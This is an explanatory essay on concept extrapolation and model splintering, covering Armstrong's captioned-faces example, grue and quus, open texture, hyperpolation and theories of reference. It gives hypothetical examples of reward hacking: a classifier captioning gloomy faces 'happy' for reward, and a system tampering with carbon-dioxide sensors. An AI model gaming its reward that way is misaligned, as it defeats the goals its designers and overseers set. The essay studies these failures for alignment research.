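# Concept extrapolation when a learned system's world model differs from its designers'

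## What does it mean to carry a concept into a different world model?

Concept extrapolation means taking a concept that people defined in one setting and applying it in another, where the old definition no longer fully fits. The term comes from AI safety research, where the concept is usually one that a machine has learned from examples, and researchers worry that the machine will extend it differently than the people who supplied the examples would. People were extending concepts to new settings long before AI. Parliaments do it when they amend a statute to cover a situation its drafters never encountered, and physicists did it when relativity changed what they could mean by "energy".

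Stuart Armstrong, head of research at Aligned AI, explains the problem with a toy case in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. An image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) learns from photographs of faces. Every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it in large letters, and every unsmiling face has "sad". The designers label the pictures accordingly and reward the system for happy ones. Expression and caption always agree, so nothing in training teaches the system to tell them apart. When it later gains the ability to change the text on the images it produces, it starts producing unsmiling faces marked "happy".

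The training set doesn't settle whether such a picture is happy. It isn't if the designers wanted a program that detects emotions, but it is if they wanted one that reads captions. Counting only these two features, four rules fit every training picture: go by the face, go by the caption, require both, or accept either. The rules disagree only about pictures in which the face and caption conflict, and the training set contains none. A system that goes by the caption can therefore produce any number of gloomy faces captioned "happy" and receive full reward. Armstrong wants the system to notice that the two features no longer occur together and to produce several candidates for what its reward could have meant. Aligned AI has since made this task into a benchmark.

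### The basic terms

A world model is whatever a person or system uses to predict one set of facts from another. For example, the ideal gas law is a small world model that predicts the temperature of a fixed amount of gas from its pressure and volume. Pressure, volume and temperature are features of this model, meaning properties that can take different values in it. A model's ontology is the kinds of things and properties it is stated in. The gas law's ontology contains bodies of gas with these three properties, but no molecules. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome, and training or planning pushes the system towards outcomes with high numbers. Designers have to define the reward function in terms of features, so problems with those features also affect the goal. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system trained on and the data it receives later.

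A set of data can contain many more features than people notice. Armstrong told AXRP about a task with pictures of handwritten digits, in which a zero above another zero is labelled "zero" and a one above another one is labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could use each curve of each zero just as well, so there are hundreds. Later data determine which of them matter. A zero above a one requires a choice between top and bottom, while a picture that joins half of one digit to half of another requires a different choice. The claim that the happy-face case has exactly two candidate readings is likewise a human judgement.

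Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, use four terms that he and Rebecca Gorman had introduced earlier:

- Model splintering is the breakdown of features or concepts when one world model gives way to another.
- Value splintering is what happens to a reward function, goal or preference when model splintering leaves it without a valid meaning.
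- Concept extrapolation is the carrying over of a feature or concept from one world model to another.
- Value extrapolation is concept extrapolation applied to a value, a goal, a preference or a reward function.

Franklin and colleagues' main example is death. Before the twentieth century, people defined it as the stopping of the heart, which was easy to check and coincided with other signs, such as permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. A policing system with this definition would now arrest heart transplant surgeons. After medicine broke the correlation, doctors adopted a definition based on the brain, and they would have to change it again if anyone learned to rebuild brains. Franklin and colleagues want an extension of a concept to preserve as much of the old meaning as possible. This assumes that someone can tell which part of the old meaning mattered, but past cases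 couldn't show that because heart and brain had failed together for centuries.

The primer also claims that every human concept outside mathematics is a bundle of correlated features, and that it splinters when those features stop occurring together. Franklin and colleagues assert this more than they argue for it. But the definitions do not depend on this claim, and a reader can accept that "death" is a bundle without accepting that every concept is.

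To illustrate value splintering, they imagine a system tasked with reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, as measured by a network of sensors. Normally a lower reading means less carbon dioxide, but a system that learns to tamper with the sensors can lower the reading without removing any carbon dioxide.

A system also cannot discard a value the way scientists can discard a factual concept. When a factual concept splinters, scientists may refine it, as they did with heat, or drop it, as they did with vitalism, to use the examples in Armstrong's *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026). The new model of a system with the goal of avoiding human suffering may predict perfectly well without any notion of suffering, but something in that model must still take over the role. Armstrong argues that unlimited data and computing power would eventually settle the factual questions, but that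 extending a value involves moral choices that observations do not settle.

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) called this problem an "ontological crisis". When an agent replaces the model in which its goal is stated, the goal may not be well defined in the new one. In 2020 Armstrong widened the question from replacing a model to any move between two imperfect models, and called the resulting breakdown "model splintering". Both gave their accounts a mathematical form.

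### Three ways a world model can change

The mildest change adds new cases but keeps the same features. For example, somebody paints a car a colour that no car has had before. Colour was already a feature, so the car just has a new value for it, and nobody doubts that it is still a car.

A model can also gain features that divide its old cases. In the ideal gas law, a litre of gas at a given temperature and pressure is a single case. Once the model includes the size of the molecules, a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen become separate cases, and each departs from the ideal law differently. This causes few problems because the old law is still a useful approximation. The change to "death" caused more, because the new distinction between a stopped heart and a dead brain divided cases that mattered in law and to families and surgeons.

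Finally, a new model may replace the ontology altogether. The original concept of inertial mass made sense only in a Newtonian universe, and the constant speed of light showed that ours is not Newtonian. A more extreme example is a system that is instructed to protect human beings but describes the world in terms of quantum fields. Its model contains no item called a human being, so somebody has to work out which field configurations count as one.

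A larger change in world model does not always give a concept more possible readings. Armstrong thinks energy and mass each had only one real successor in relativity, though he cautions that physicists may have discarded others. Temperature, a more everyday concept, has two successors, the physicist's quantity (the derivative of energy with respect to entropy) and the felt warmth that neuroscientists study.

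When his interviewer asked whether he meant only changes in the laws of nature or also a move to a slightly unfamiliar place, Armstrong answered that "all of these are on a continuum", with the repainted car at one end and a change of ontology at the other. This view has some merit. In each case a concept has a settled use in some range of situations and needs one outside it, and the happy-face case can count as either of the milder changes, depending on whether the system already had face and caption as separate features. But the cases may still need different methods. Armstrong (2026) calls the decision to group these problems together a judgement call and the crux of his programme. He expects that only trying it will show whether the problems belong together or are unconnected.

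### Whether distribution shift is splintering

Franklin and colleagues treat splintering as a variation on "out-of-distribution" behaviour, the machine-learning term for what a system does with data unlike its training set. Their wording varies somewhat. In one passage they describe splintering as a change in the environment that makes old definitions invalid, and in another they say it arises when an AI system moves from one imperfect model to another. The environment can change without the system's model changing, and vice versa.

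A commenter on Armstrong's 2020 post distinguished splintering from distribution shift. Suppose a classifier that sorts small colour pictures into cats and dogs is trained only on black cats and white dogs, so it learns to go by colour. If it is then shown white cats, black dogs and a few cats that look a bit like pandas, it is well outside its training distribution, but its model hasn't changed. The model still has the same possible pictures, the same two labels and the same probabilities connecting them. The commenter added that most deep neural networks are like this, because their designers fix the set of features in advance and learning changes only the parameters. On this view, splintering occurs when a system's own learning changes its model, while distribution shift comes from outside the system and can leave the model as it was. The commenter also allowed for a looser usage, in which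 splintering is one phenomenon with two possible causes.

Armstrong asked in reply why the distinction was important, since insights about one situation may well apply to the other. The commenter answered that it matters for prevention. Engineers who fear distribution shift can improve the environment or have the system detect when its situation is unfamiliar. If they fear the system's own revisions, they have to build something into the learning process that makes dangerous revisions less likely. The commenter agreed that once the bad situation has arrived, the remedies may be much the same, such as switching the agent off. Armstrong was more interested in what an agent could do for itself when it suspects that a situation is beyond its abilities, ideally without anyone switching it off. He thought detection would be a matter of degree.

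The commenter proposed one safeguard against revisions, which is to state the reward only in terms that every later model will keep, namely the readings of the agent's physical sensors and the commands to its motors. The reward then stays well defined, but, as the carbon dioxide example shows, it is now about the sensors, which the system can tamper with. Commands to motors are not entirely safe either. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent whose planning model comes to include a representation of the agent's own computing hardware. Such a model could connect the motors to the output of the represented hardware and ignore the action that the agent is supposed to be evaluating. A large record of observations, especially one that includes random exploration, will usually lead the agent to the correct connection, but not always.

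The commenter seems to be right about causes, and the distinction is worth keeping. The claim that networks have a fixed set of features is harder to assess, because it depends on what counts as a feature. If an image classifier's features are its pixels, learning can never add one. The commenter conceded something close to this, that a modeller can describe any system as having fixed features by assigning every change to the probabilities. But with further training, a network may learn to distinguish smiles from captions that it used to confuse, and it would be odd to say that nothing had been added. Identifying what was added requires looking at what the network computes between the pixels and the answer.

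### How a neural network can hold a concept

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers from the list before it, using weights that stay fixed after training. The numbers in these lists are called activations, and they vary with the input. A layer with a thousand activations represents each input as a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and no designer decides in advance what any of the numbers will stand for.

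A concept may correspond to a direction in this space rather than to a single number. If h is the vector of activations and w is a vector of length one, then w·h, the sum of the products of their matching entries, measures how far the picture lies in the direction of w. In this sense, a network can be said to hold the concept "smiling" if smiling faces lie far along one direction and other faces do not. We call such a direction an internal feature, to distinguish it from features like colour or pressure, which belong to a world model. Smile and caption might have separate directions or share one.

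To look for a concept they already have in mind, researchers use a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a network's activations whether the input has the concept. They collect inputs with and without the concept, record the activations h, and fit a direction w and a constant b so that 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)) is near one for inputs with the concept and near zero for the rest. Then they test the probe on held-out inputs. High accuracy means that the information is in that layer in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it to reach its answer. Since a probe also learns from labelled examples, one trained on the captioned faces could be detecting the smile or the word.

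A sparse autoencoder is a second, usually much simpler network that learns, without labels, a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, often many more than the layer has activations. It approximates each set of activations h as a fixed vector b plus a weighted sum of a few directions: h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where the weights f are never negative and nearly all are zero. In a common version, training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights, which discourages the use of many directions at once. Researchers then name each direction based on their own interpretation of the inputs that give it a large weight. If a direction has a large weight for every smiling face marked "happy", they might call it "smile" or "caption", and they can't tell which name is right from pictures in which the two always appear together.

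## Why do a definition and its training examples not settle how a concept extends?

The captioned faces fit four different rules because they covered only two of the four possible combinations of face and caption. The same calculation works for any concept with yes-or-no answers. If there are n possible cases, there are 2^n rules, one for each way of answering all of them. Labels for k of the cases eliminate every rule that gets any of them wrong, leaving 2^(n−k). For the faces, n is 4 and k is 2, so four rules remain. Another thousand photographs of smiling faces marked "happy" would not eliminate any of these rules, because they repeat a case that is already labelled.

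For any case outside the training set, half of the rules that fit the training labels give yes and half give no. Adding features increases the number of rules that fit. Suppose brightness is also a feature with two values, and every training picture is bright. There are now eight possible cases and only two of them are labelled, so 64 rules fit. One of them uses the face in bright pictures and the caption in dark ones.

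Probability doesn't remove the problem. A Bayesian learner gives each rule a prior probability and multiplies it by the probability of the observed labels under that rule. Under every surviving rule the observed labels were certain, so for any two survivors r₁ and r₂

P(r₁ | data) / P(r₂ | data) = P(r₁) / P(r₂).

The odds between them are still those of the learner's prior, the probabilities it started with before any data. Armstrong told AXRP that having such a prior is "a bit of a cheat" in this setting. A neural network has no explicit prior, but its design and training procedure favour some rules over others, and only experiments can show which.

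### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example of this problem in 1954. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* defines his invented word by reference to a fixed time t. A thing that someone observes before t is grue if it is green, and any other thing is grue if it is blue. Let t be midnight tonight. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and every one of them is also grue. If we expect future emeralds to be green, then we expect a green stone from the mine tomorrow. If we expect them to be grue, we expect a blue one. The past emeralds fit both expectations equally well. (No stone has to change colour for this. A grue stone is simply one with the right combination of colour and date of first observation.)

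Goodman showed that whether a word's definition includes a date depends on the vocabulary we start with. Let "bleen" mean blue and observed before t, or green and not observed before t. Somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define green as "grue and observed before t, or bleen and not observed before t". They would then be suspicious of "green" because its definition includes a date, just as most people are at first suspicious of "grue".

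Goodman's own answer was that when two predicates fit the evidence equally well, we should extend the more entrenched one, meaning the one people have used more in past predictions. People have often used "green" in predictions and almost never "grue". This rule describes what people do quite well, but it is weaker as a justification because the record of use could have been different. It also helps little with new concepts, which have no such record. An image classifier trained from scratch has no record of past use either. A language model trained on human writing more plausibly has one, at least for concepts that people have written about.

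### Plus and quus

Goodman asked which prediction the evidence supports. Saul Kripke, in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, asked what makes it true that a person meant one rule and not another. Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets out the rival rule, "quus":

x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

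A person asked for 68 + 57 answers 125. Kripke's imaginary sceptic replies that the answer should be 5, because the person has always used "+" to mean quus, a function that gives 5 for these numbers. The sceptic grants that the person's memory is perfect and that 68 and 57 sum to 125. He asks which fact about the person made "+" mean addition. The instructions the person gave himself in the past don't settle this, because they amounted to "only a finite number of examples", as Kripke puts it in a line quoted in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*.

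One reply is that the person learned a procedure for adding two numbers, which is to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. But the person has also counted only finitely many heaps, so the sceptic can say that "count" meant "quount", which agrees with counting for all heaps so far and differs for larger ones. The sceptic can reinterpret any further rule that explains "count" in the same way.

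A more promising reply is that the person meant plus because he was disposed to answer 125 if asked. The sceptic has three objections, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. First, dispositions are finite too, since some numbers are too long for anyone to take in, and another deviant rule could differ from addition only for those numbers. Second, people can be disposed to make mistakes. If somebody reliably answers 10 to 6 + 5 and 11 to 6 + 6, we want to say he is adding badly, but the dispositional account implies that he is correctly computing something else. Third, a description of how a person will answer doesn't establish how he ought to answer, given what he means.

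The last two objections also apply to trained systems. Engineers can test a classifier's disposition by running it on an unsmiling face marked "happy" and seeing what it answers. But whether the answer is a mistake depends on what they meant by "happy", and their intention may not cover this case either.

Kripke's Wittgenstein gives up the search for a fact that settles what someone means by "plus". On his view, we may say that someone means plus if her answers agree with the community's in enough cases. This standard works only where the community already has an answer, but concept extrapolation is about cases the community has never considered.

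### Written definitions

If examples leave the concept open, a written definition may not settle it either. Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most empirical concepts have gaps even after they are defined, and he called this "open texture". In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) say that a predicate P has open texture if there could be an object a such that neither the established use of P nor the facts outside language determine whether P applies to a.

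Waismann imagines an animal next door that looks and purrs like a cat, but later grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. The way we use "cat" doesn't settle whether it is a strange cat or a new species. The same problem can arise for gold, even though chemists in his day could define it by the lines in its spectrum. If a substance passed every chemical test for gold but also emitted a new kind of radiation, they would have to amend the definition.

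Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but a committee can remedy that by agreeing to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres, because it knows in advance where the doubtful cases lie. With open texture, nobody knows where doubt will arise, so nobody can write a rule to prevent it. "Mother" was a fairly precise word until medicine made it possible for one woman to provide the egg, another to carry the foetus and a third to bring up the child. Shapiro and Roberts suggest that the normal use of such words rested on a presupposition, here that the three roles go together, and that the gap became visible when the presupposition failed. The heart-based definition of death also rested on a presupposition that later failed.

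Speakers usually cope with new cases by ruling on them, letting the word take on two senses, or coining terms such as "gestational mother". They make these decisions after a case has arrived, but a system that acts on its own has to do something before they decide.

*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann's argument for not separating claims about meaning from claims about what we can know. The criticism seems fair for his cat example, which starts from whether anyone can be certain that there is a cat next door. It has less force against the "mother" example, where everyone could know all the facts about the three women and still not know which of them the word refers to.

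### Simplicity

The obvious reply to all these examples is that a learner should prefer the simplest rule that fits. Quus needs an extra clause, and so does grue. But grue and bleen have already shown that the length of a definition depends on the vocabulary. There is a well-known partial remedy, which is to measure a rule's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. For any two programming languages A and B there is a constant c, the length of a program that translates between them, such that

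K_A(r) ≤ K_B(r) + c

for every rule r, where K is the length of the shortest program in the language named. So the choice of language can't make a hugely complex rule look simple. It can still reverse the order of two rules whose lengths differ by less than the constant, and grue and green are that close.

Simplicity may also fail to favour the rule that people want. On the AXRP podcast, Armstrong described a system trained on videos of happy people. He thinks "produce videos like these" will always explain its training rewards best, because it fits them perfectly. The intended reading, which concerns actual people outside the videos, ranks lower on fit or simplicity. He believes, but hasn't proved, that the intended reading still ranks much higher than a random alternative, such as the movements of Jupiter's moons, and that a system could rule out the first reading and find the intended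 one next. If so, simplicity is useful for narrowing down the possible rules, but not for making the final choice.

Kripke's sceptic rejects the appeal to simplicity for another reason. A preference for simple hypotheses can help us guess what someone meant only if there was already a fact about what they meant, and the sceptic disputes that there was.

### Natural properties

David Lewis based the missing ranking on the world instead of on a language. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* explains, he held that any set of actual and possible objects corresponds to a property, that of belonging to the set, so being grue is as much a property as being green. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he added that some properties are more natural than others. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* describes how he used this distinction in his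 theory of meaning. He held that fit with people's use of a word isn't enough to select an interpretation, and that interpretations are more "eligible" if they assign more natural referents. Plus and quus may fit a person's past sums equally well, but plus is the more natural function, so "+" means plus.

Philosophers still argue about this theory. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* disputes the standard account of how Lewis used naturalness, and *No Work For a Theory of Universals* (2015) tries to rebuild several of his theories, including his theory of reference, without perfectly natural properties.

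The more pressing limit for concept extrapolation is that many of the concepts people care about are not very natural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts natural properties such as "being composed entirely of carbon dioxide molecules" with less natural ones such as "being a cappuccino". A preference for natural properties would help a system told to reduce carbon dioxide, since the gas is a far more natural target than "whatever lowers the readings of these sensors". But happiness, death and fairness seem more like the cappuccino. There may be several equally natural properties near each of them, or no natural property at all.

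Even scientific terms may not get complete boundaries from a definition and examples. Shapiro and Roberts note that how we classify things depends on our purpose. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while botanists group them with oranges. Shapiro and Roberts take no position on whether nature has its own divisions for words to follow, but they point out that words that do follow such divisions apply only in worlds with the same divisions as ours.

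### The blockchain objection

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong for AXRP, gave an everyday version of grue. The Bitcoin blockchain, the public record of transactions in that currency, keeps growing, so it is almost always longer than ever before. Suppose a system has learned that Filan wants a high bank balance, from evidence that all dates from when the chain was shorter. He might always want a high balance, or he might want a high one until the chain reaches a certain length and a low one after that, and the evidence fits both possibilities. Filan asked whether concepts are therefore splintering all the time. Armstrong agreed that they are and that the number of possible extensions keeps growing, but said that the number of useful and acceptable ones does not.

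Armstrong first suggested combining the candidate values conservatively, for example by adding their logarithms. This works when the values differ without being strictly opposed. If a system divides one unit of resources between human flourishing and paperclips, and gives flourishing a share s, then log s + log(1 − s) is greatest at s = 1/2, so both get something. But suppose one candidate value is a bank balance b and the other is M − b, where M is the highest possible balance. The sum of the logarithms is then greatest at b = M/2, a half-full account, which is unsatisfactory on either reading. He accepted that the method fails in such cases and called it a placeholder for a fuller one.

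His main advice was to ignore grue-like flips unless there is evidence for them. A person who planned to cash out on a certain date would probably have said so or behaved accordingly. If nothing that seems relevant has changed, the system should carry on as before.

Filan asked how anyone would program this, and Armstrong appealed to averaging. If someone has always valued human life at X, he argued, a sudden drop to zero and a sudden jump to 2X are equally odd, and they average out to X. Filan objected that X and −X average out to zero, which would leave the system indifferent to human life. The arithmetic favours Filan, because averaging needs a prior and can't supply one. Zero and 2X are balanced around X only because Armstrong has already taken X as the default. A learner whose default was −X could pair zero with −2X and return to −X.

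Armstrong then offered three sources for the prior. The first is complexity, though he didn't want to rely on it too much. The second is that human values in general don't suddenly reverse. The third is what he calls meta-preferences, meaning preferences about one's own preferences. If you asked people whether they would like to value the opposite once the blockchain gets longer, they would tend to say no. He also thought a programmer could simply write in a rule against random reversals.

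These suggestions are sensible and would probably give the right answer about the bank account, but they assume that the system already describes the world in roughly our terms. What counts as a reversal depends on the vocabulary used, and for a speaker of "grue" and "bleen", a green emerald tomorrow is a reversal. All the evidence that values don't flip comes from times when the chain was shorter. People's answers to survey questions also need interpreting, as the marble-counting procedure did. Armstrong concedes part of this, saying that nobody can get from observations to values without some assumptions about how people's statements relate to their values.

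The advice is also risky when a new feature does matter. Filan contrasted the blockchain with a future in which something has switched off everyone's consciousness. Everybody in the training data was conscious, so the labels contain no more evidence about this feature than about longer blockchains. A system that ignored every feature its labels gave no evidence about would ignore both. Armstrong replied that humans are very clear about which one is relevant. That is true, but the system needs to get that judgement from somewhere other than the labelled examples.

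### Unlabelled data and the stacked digits

Unlabelled data can supply some of what is missing. In Armstrong's stacked digits example, suppose a picture can contain 200 different curves and strokes, each either present or absent. In principle that allows 2^200 combinations, and the system has labels for two of them, the pair of zeros and the pair of ones.

Suppose the system then gets many unlabelled pictures in which a zero stands above a one or a one above a zero. The strokes of the top digit still appear together, as do those of the bottom digit, but the top digit no longer predicts the bottom one. The 200 features now form two groups, with four possible combinations. Two of these have labels, which leaves the same four rules as with the captioned faces. Armstrong told AXRP that he had never thought of unlabelled data as playing this role until he worked with image classifiers.

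This is a large reduction, and it answers some of the sceptical worries in practice. A system needn't consider a rule based on the upper-left curve alone if that curve never appears apart from the rest of the digit. But the unlabelled pictures don't determine whether "zero" refers to the top digit or the bottom one. Armstrong considers that choice the smaller problem. He thinks most of the problem is solved once a system has narrowed the candidates to videos of happy people and actual happy people, because the right reading is then among them.

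The method also depends on the features varying somewhere in the data. Unlabelled pictures from a world in which everyone is conscious can't show what happens when consciousness and the other signs of a person don't occur together.

### Hyperpolation

Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, gives a geometrical account of why a feature that has never varied is harder to deal with. Think of each example as a point x_i, with one coordinate for each feature. Any weighted sum of these points whose weights add up to one is an affine combination. If the weights also all lie between zero and one, it is a convex combination. Predicting the value at a new point is then

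- interpolation, if the point is a convex combination of the examples;
- extrapolation, if it is an affine combination but not a convex one;
- hyperpolation, if it is neither.

The convex combinations of two examples form the line segment between them, and the affine combinations form the whole line through them. Hyperpolation means predicting a value at a point off that line.

The captioned faces turn out to be a case of hyperpolation. Write a smile as 1 in the first coordinate and the caption "happy" as 1 in the second. The training pictures all lie at (1, 1) or (0, 0), and their affine combinations are the points where the two coordinates are equal. An unsmiling face marked "happy" is at (0, 1), off the line. One labelled picture of a smiling face marked "sad", at (1, 0), would change this, because

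(0, 1) = (0, 0) + (1, 1) − (1, 0),

and the weights 1, 1 and −1 add up to one. The gloomy face is now a matter of extrapolation. If the designers label the new picture "happy", and the rule is a weighted sum of the two features plus a constant, the gloomy face must get 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, so it isn't happy. A rule that accepts either feature would still disagree, but the system now has evidence about the direction in which it has to move.

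These categories depend on the choice of coordinates. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) uses only two of them and counts everything outside the convex combinations as extrapolation. It shows that the chance of a new sample falling inside shrinks to zero as dimensions are added, unless the number of samples grows exponentially. By that standard, a classifier that works on raw pixels extrapolates nearly all the time, even when it does well. By Ord's standard it might never hyperpolate, because one more picture than there are pixels can be enough for the affine combinations to fill the entire space. The gloomy face lies off the line only if smile and caption are the coordinates. Ord suggests extending his definition to curved surfaces, since natural data tend to lie near a surface of much lower dimension than the space around it. Applying the extended definition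 would require finding that surface.

Ord grants that hyperpolation has no unique solution, but says the same is true of interpolation and extrapolation. The simplest method is to assume the new feature makes no difference. If f(x) is the known function and y is the new feature, this means setting f(x, y) = f(x), which Ord calls nearest-neighbour hyperpolation. Armstrong's advice about the blockchain amounts to the same method.

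The data sometimes support a better extrapolation than assuming that a variable which never changed makes no difference. Suppose scientists measure a curve along a line and find that f(x) = cos(√(x² + 400)). The 400 looks arbitrary. Replacing it with y² gives cos(√(x² + y²)), a pattern of circular ripples, and the original curve is the slice through it at y = −20. At x = 0, y = 0, the ripple pattern has the value 1, while assuming that y makes no difference gives cos 20, or about 0.41. Ord conjectures that the ripple pattern is the best answer, apart from its mirror image on the other side of the line, because the whole pattern is simpler than the slice. The line also crosses the ripples at many distances and angles from their centre, so the data contain evidence of the circular shape even though y never changes. Ord cites a 2012 psychology experiment by Lucas, Sterling and Kemp in which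 people generalised in this way.

He thinks there may be a single best answer other than "no difference" only when the whole is simpler than the slice. Physics has provided some cases of this. Armstrong similarly told AXRP that extending a concept is easy if the everyday version approximates something simple underneath, as has mostly been true in physics, but that human values clearly aren't pieces of one well-defined function.

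Ord warns that if a feature y is new to the model but was already varying unnoticed in the world, the apparent effect of x on f may have been due to y. In that case the system can't keep its old rule and add a correction for y, because the old rule was partly wrong about x.

Experience with other cases can make up for missing data. A single photograph of a tree in autumn shows no change over time, but we expect the leaves to fall and not to rise because we have seen other trees. Ord notes that programs that turn a still image into a video also do this well because they trained on many images together with the frames that followed. But nobody can assemble such a training set for a feature that has never varied in anyone's experience.

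## When is it still the same concept after the theory has changed?

For two centuries after Newton, physicists measured the masses only of things that move slowly compared with light. Relativity later distinguished two quantities that both fit those measurements. A body's rest mass, m₀, is the mass that someone travelling alongside it would measure. Its relativistic mass, m, is its total energy divided by c², where c is the speed of light. If the body moves at speed v, then

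m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²).

Relativity distinguishes rest mass from relativistic mass, which increases with speed. At the Earth's orbital speed of about 30 kilometres a second, the two differ by about five parts in a billion, so Newton's use of "mass" left open which of them he meant, much as the captioned faces leave open whether "happy" means the expression or the caption. Physicists kept the word, but philosophers have disagreed since the 1960s about whether they also kept the concept.

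### Meaning from the theory

In 1962, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend both argued that a scientific term gets its meaning from the theory it belongs to, so when scientists replace the theory, they replace the concept too, even if they keep the word. Kuhn and Feyerabend called the old and new theories "incommensurable", a term from geometry for two lengths that no common unit measures exactly, such as the side and diagonal of a square.

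Physics textbooks seem to refute this, because they derive Newton's laws from Einstein's by assuming that speeds are small. *Meaning spaces* takes up Kuhn's reply that the derived statements only look Newtonian. The derivation doesn't change the meaning of "mass", so the word still refers to a quantity that can turn into energy, unlike Newton's mass.

The view is most convincing where the old term has no good translation. Medieval physicists explained the flight of a thrown stone by "impetus", an inner cause that kept it moving and that grew with its speed and its quantity of matter. "Momentum" is not a good translation, because in Newtonian physics steady motion needs no cause. "Motion" is another example. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, point out that Aristotelian physics set out to explain changes of quality, so that a ripening apple is in motion, while Newtonian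 physics deals with projectiles. They think an Aristotelian and a Newtonian could not have a productive conversation about motion.

Rival theories are supposed to disagree, but if Newton and Einstein meant different things by "mass", then "mass does not depend on speed" and "mass depends on speed" are compatible, like remarks about two people who share a name. Kuhn granted that most of the vocabulary keeps its meaning through a revolution, so scientists can still compare many predictions. His critics added that he had no trouble explaining Aristotle's concepts in modern English. He answered that a historian learns an old vocabulary as one learns a foreign language, and that people can learn a language without being able to translate it. This seems right about learning a language, but it doesn't explain what Newton was wrong about.

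A change of meaning also differs from a change of reference. *Reference Change of Natural Kind Terms* examines Kuhn's dispute with Hilary Putnam on this point and concludes that natural kind terms can change their reference, but that nobody has conclusively shown that changes of theory cause this.

### Reference from samples

Two people can hold different theories about a thing and still be talking about the same thing. In the 1970s, Kripke and Putnam developed this observation into a theory of reference. Putnam (1973) argued against two assumptions that philosophers had long held together: that knowing a term's meaning is a matter of being in a certain psychological state, and that the meaning determines what the term applies to.

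Putnam's counterexample was Twin Earth, a planet where the clear, drinkable liquid in the rivers is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew what the liquid was made of, an Earth speaker and a Twin Earth speaker have the same thoughts about the stuff each calls "water", but he held that one refers to H₂O and the other to XYZ. If so, what speakers have in their heads is not enough to determine what they refer to.

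*Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (Devitt and Porter, 2021) describes the theory that grew out of such cases. People attach a term to some samples, and later speakers borrow the term from them. It then applies to whatever has the same underlying structure as the samples, even if everything speakers believe about the kind is false. Kripke imagined discovering that an optical illusion had misled us and that tigers have three legs and no stripes. He thought "tiger" would still refer to those animals.

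This accounts well for the history of water. People who thought water was an element and people who think it is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen were referring to the same stuff, so the chemists could correct their predecessors without changing the subject. Deep structure also matters for practical reasons. As *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind* notes, we can see one glass of water dissolve sugar and expect the next to do the same because both are H₂O.

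Every sample belongs to many kinds. A glass of water is a sample of H₂O, of liquid, of compounds of hydrogen, and of things people drink. Philosophers call this the "qua problem", from the Latin for "as", because a sample fixes a word's reference only when it is taken *as* a sample of a particular kind. Rane and colleagues retell the best-known version, by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean a rabbit, a temporal stage of a rabbit or an undetached part of one, and pointing again would not show which.

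The philosopher Haukioja examines the step from samples to chemistry in a standard form of the argument:

1. Something is a sample of water if and only if it is a sample of the same substance as this.
2. This has the chemical structure H₂O.
3. Being a sample of the same substance consists in having the same chemical structure.
4. Therefore, every sample of water must have the chemical structure H₂O.

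Leaving the qua problem aside, the theory of reference plausibly supports the first premise, and chemists have established that the sample is H₂O. Haukioja observes that neither supports premise 3. That premise is a separate claim of essentialism, the view that members of a kind share a nature that makes them what they are. *Externalism without Essentialism* raises the same problem for Putnam, who later distanced himself from Kripke's essentialism. The paper argues that without essentialism, Putnam loses the notion of "same substance" that he needed both for Twin Earth and for keeping reference fixed when theories change.

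Premise 3 does not settle every case. Heavy water consists of oxygen and a form of hydrogen with an extra neutron. It looks like ordinary water but is poisonous in large amounts, and it is not obvious whether "the same chemical structure" includes it.

The argument also works only for certain words. *Twin Earth, Dry Earth, and Knowing the Width of Water* lists the conditions for a Twin Earth case, including that "water" is meant to express a natural kind concept. *Water is not H2O* identifies a related assumption, that the kinds of ordinary language correspond to those of science. If they don't, chemists can't discover by analysing samples what "water" applies to. For "happy" or "mother", there may be no hidden structure to find.

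### Whether people go by deep structure

Several studies have put Twin Earth cases to non-philosophers. In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe recruited 600 people online and gave each a story about a liquid, a metal or an animal that lacked the deep structure of water, gold or tigers. In some versions it looked and behaved just like the familiar kind, and in others it did not. Participants chose one of three statements. For the liquid, these were that it is water, that it is not, or that there is a sense in which it is water but ultimately also a sense in which it is "not truly water at all". The researchers analysed the responses of the 391 people who answered two comprehension questions correctly.

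When the liquid looked like water, 54% chose the two-senses statement, 25% said it was not water and 21% said it was. The two-senses statement was also the most common choice for gold (68%) and tigers (42%). Putnam's verdict was therefore a minority view in the cases that philosophers had built to support it. When the appearance was different too, 69% to 81% said the thing was not a member of the kind.

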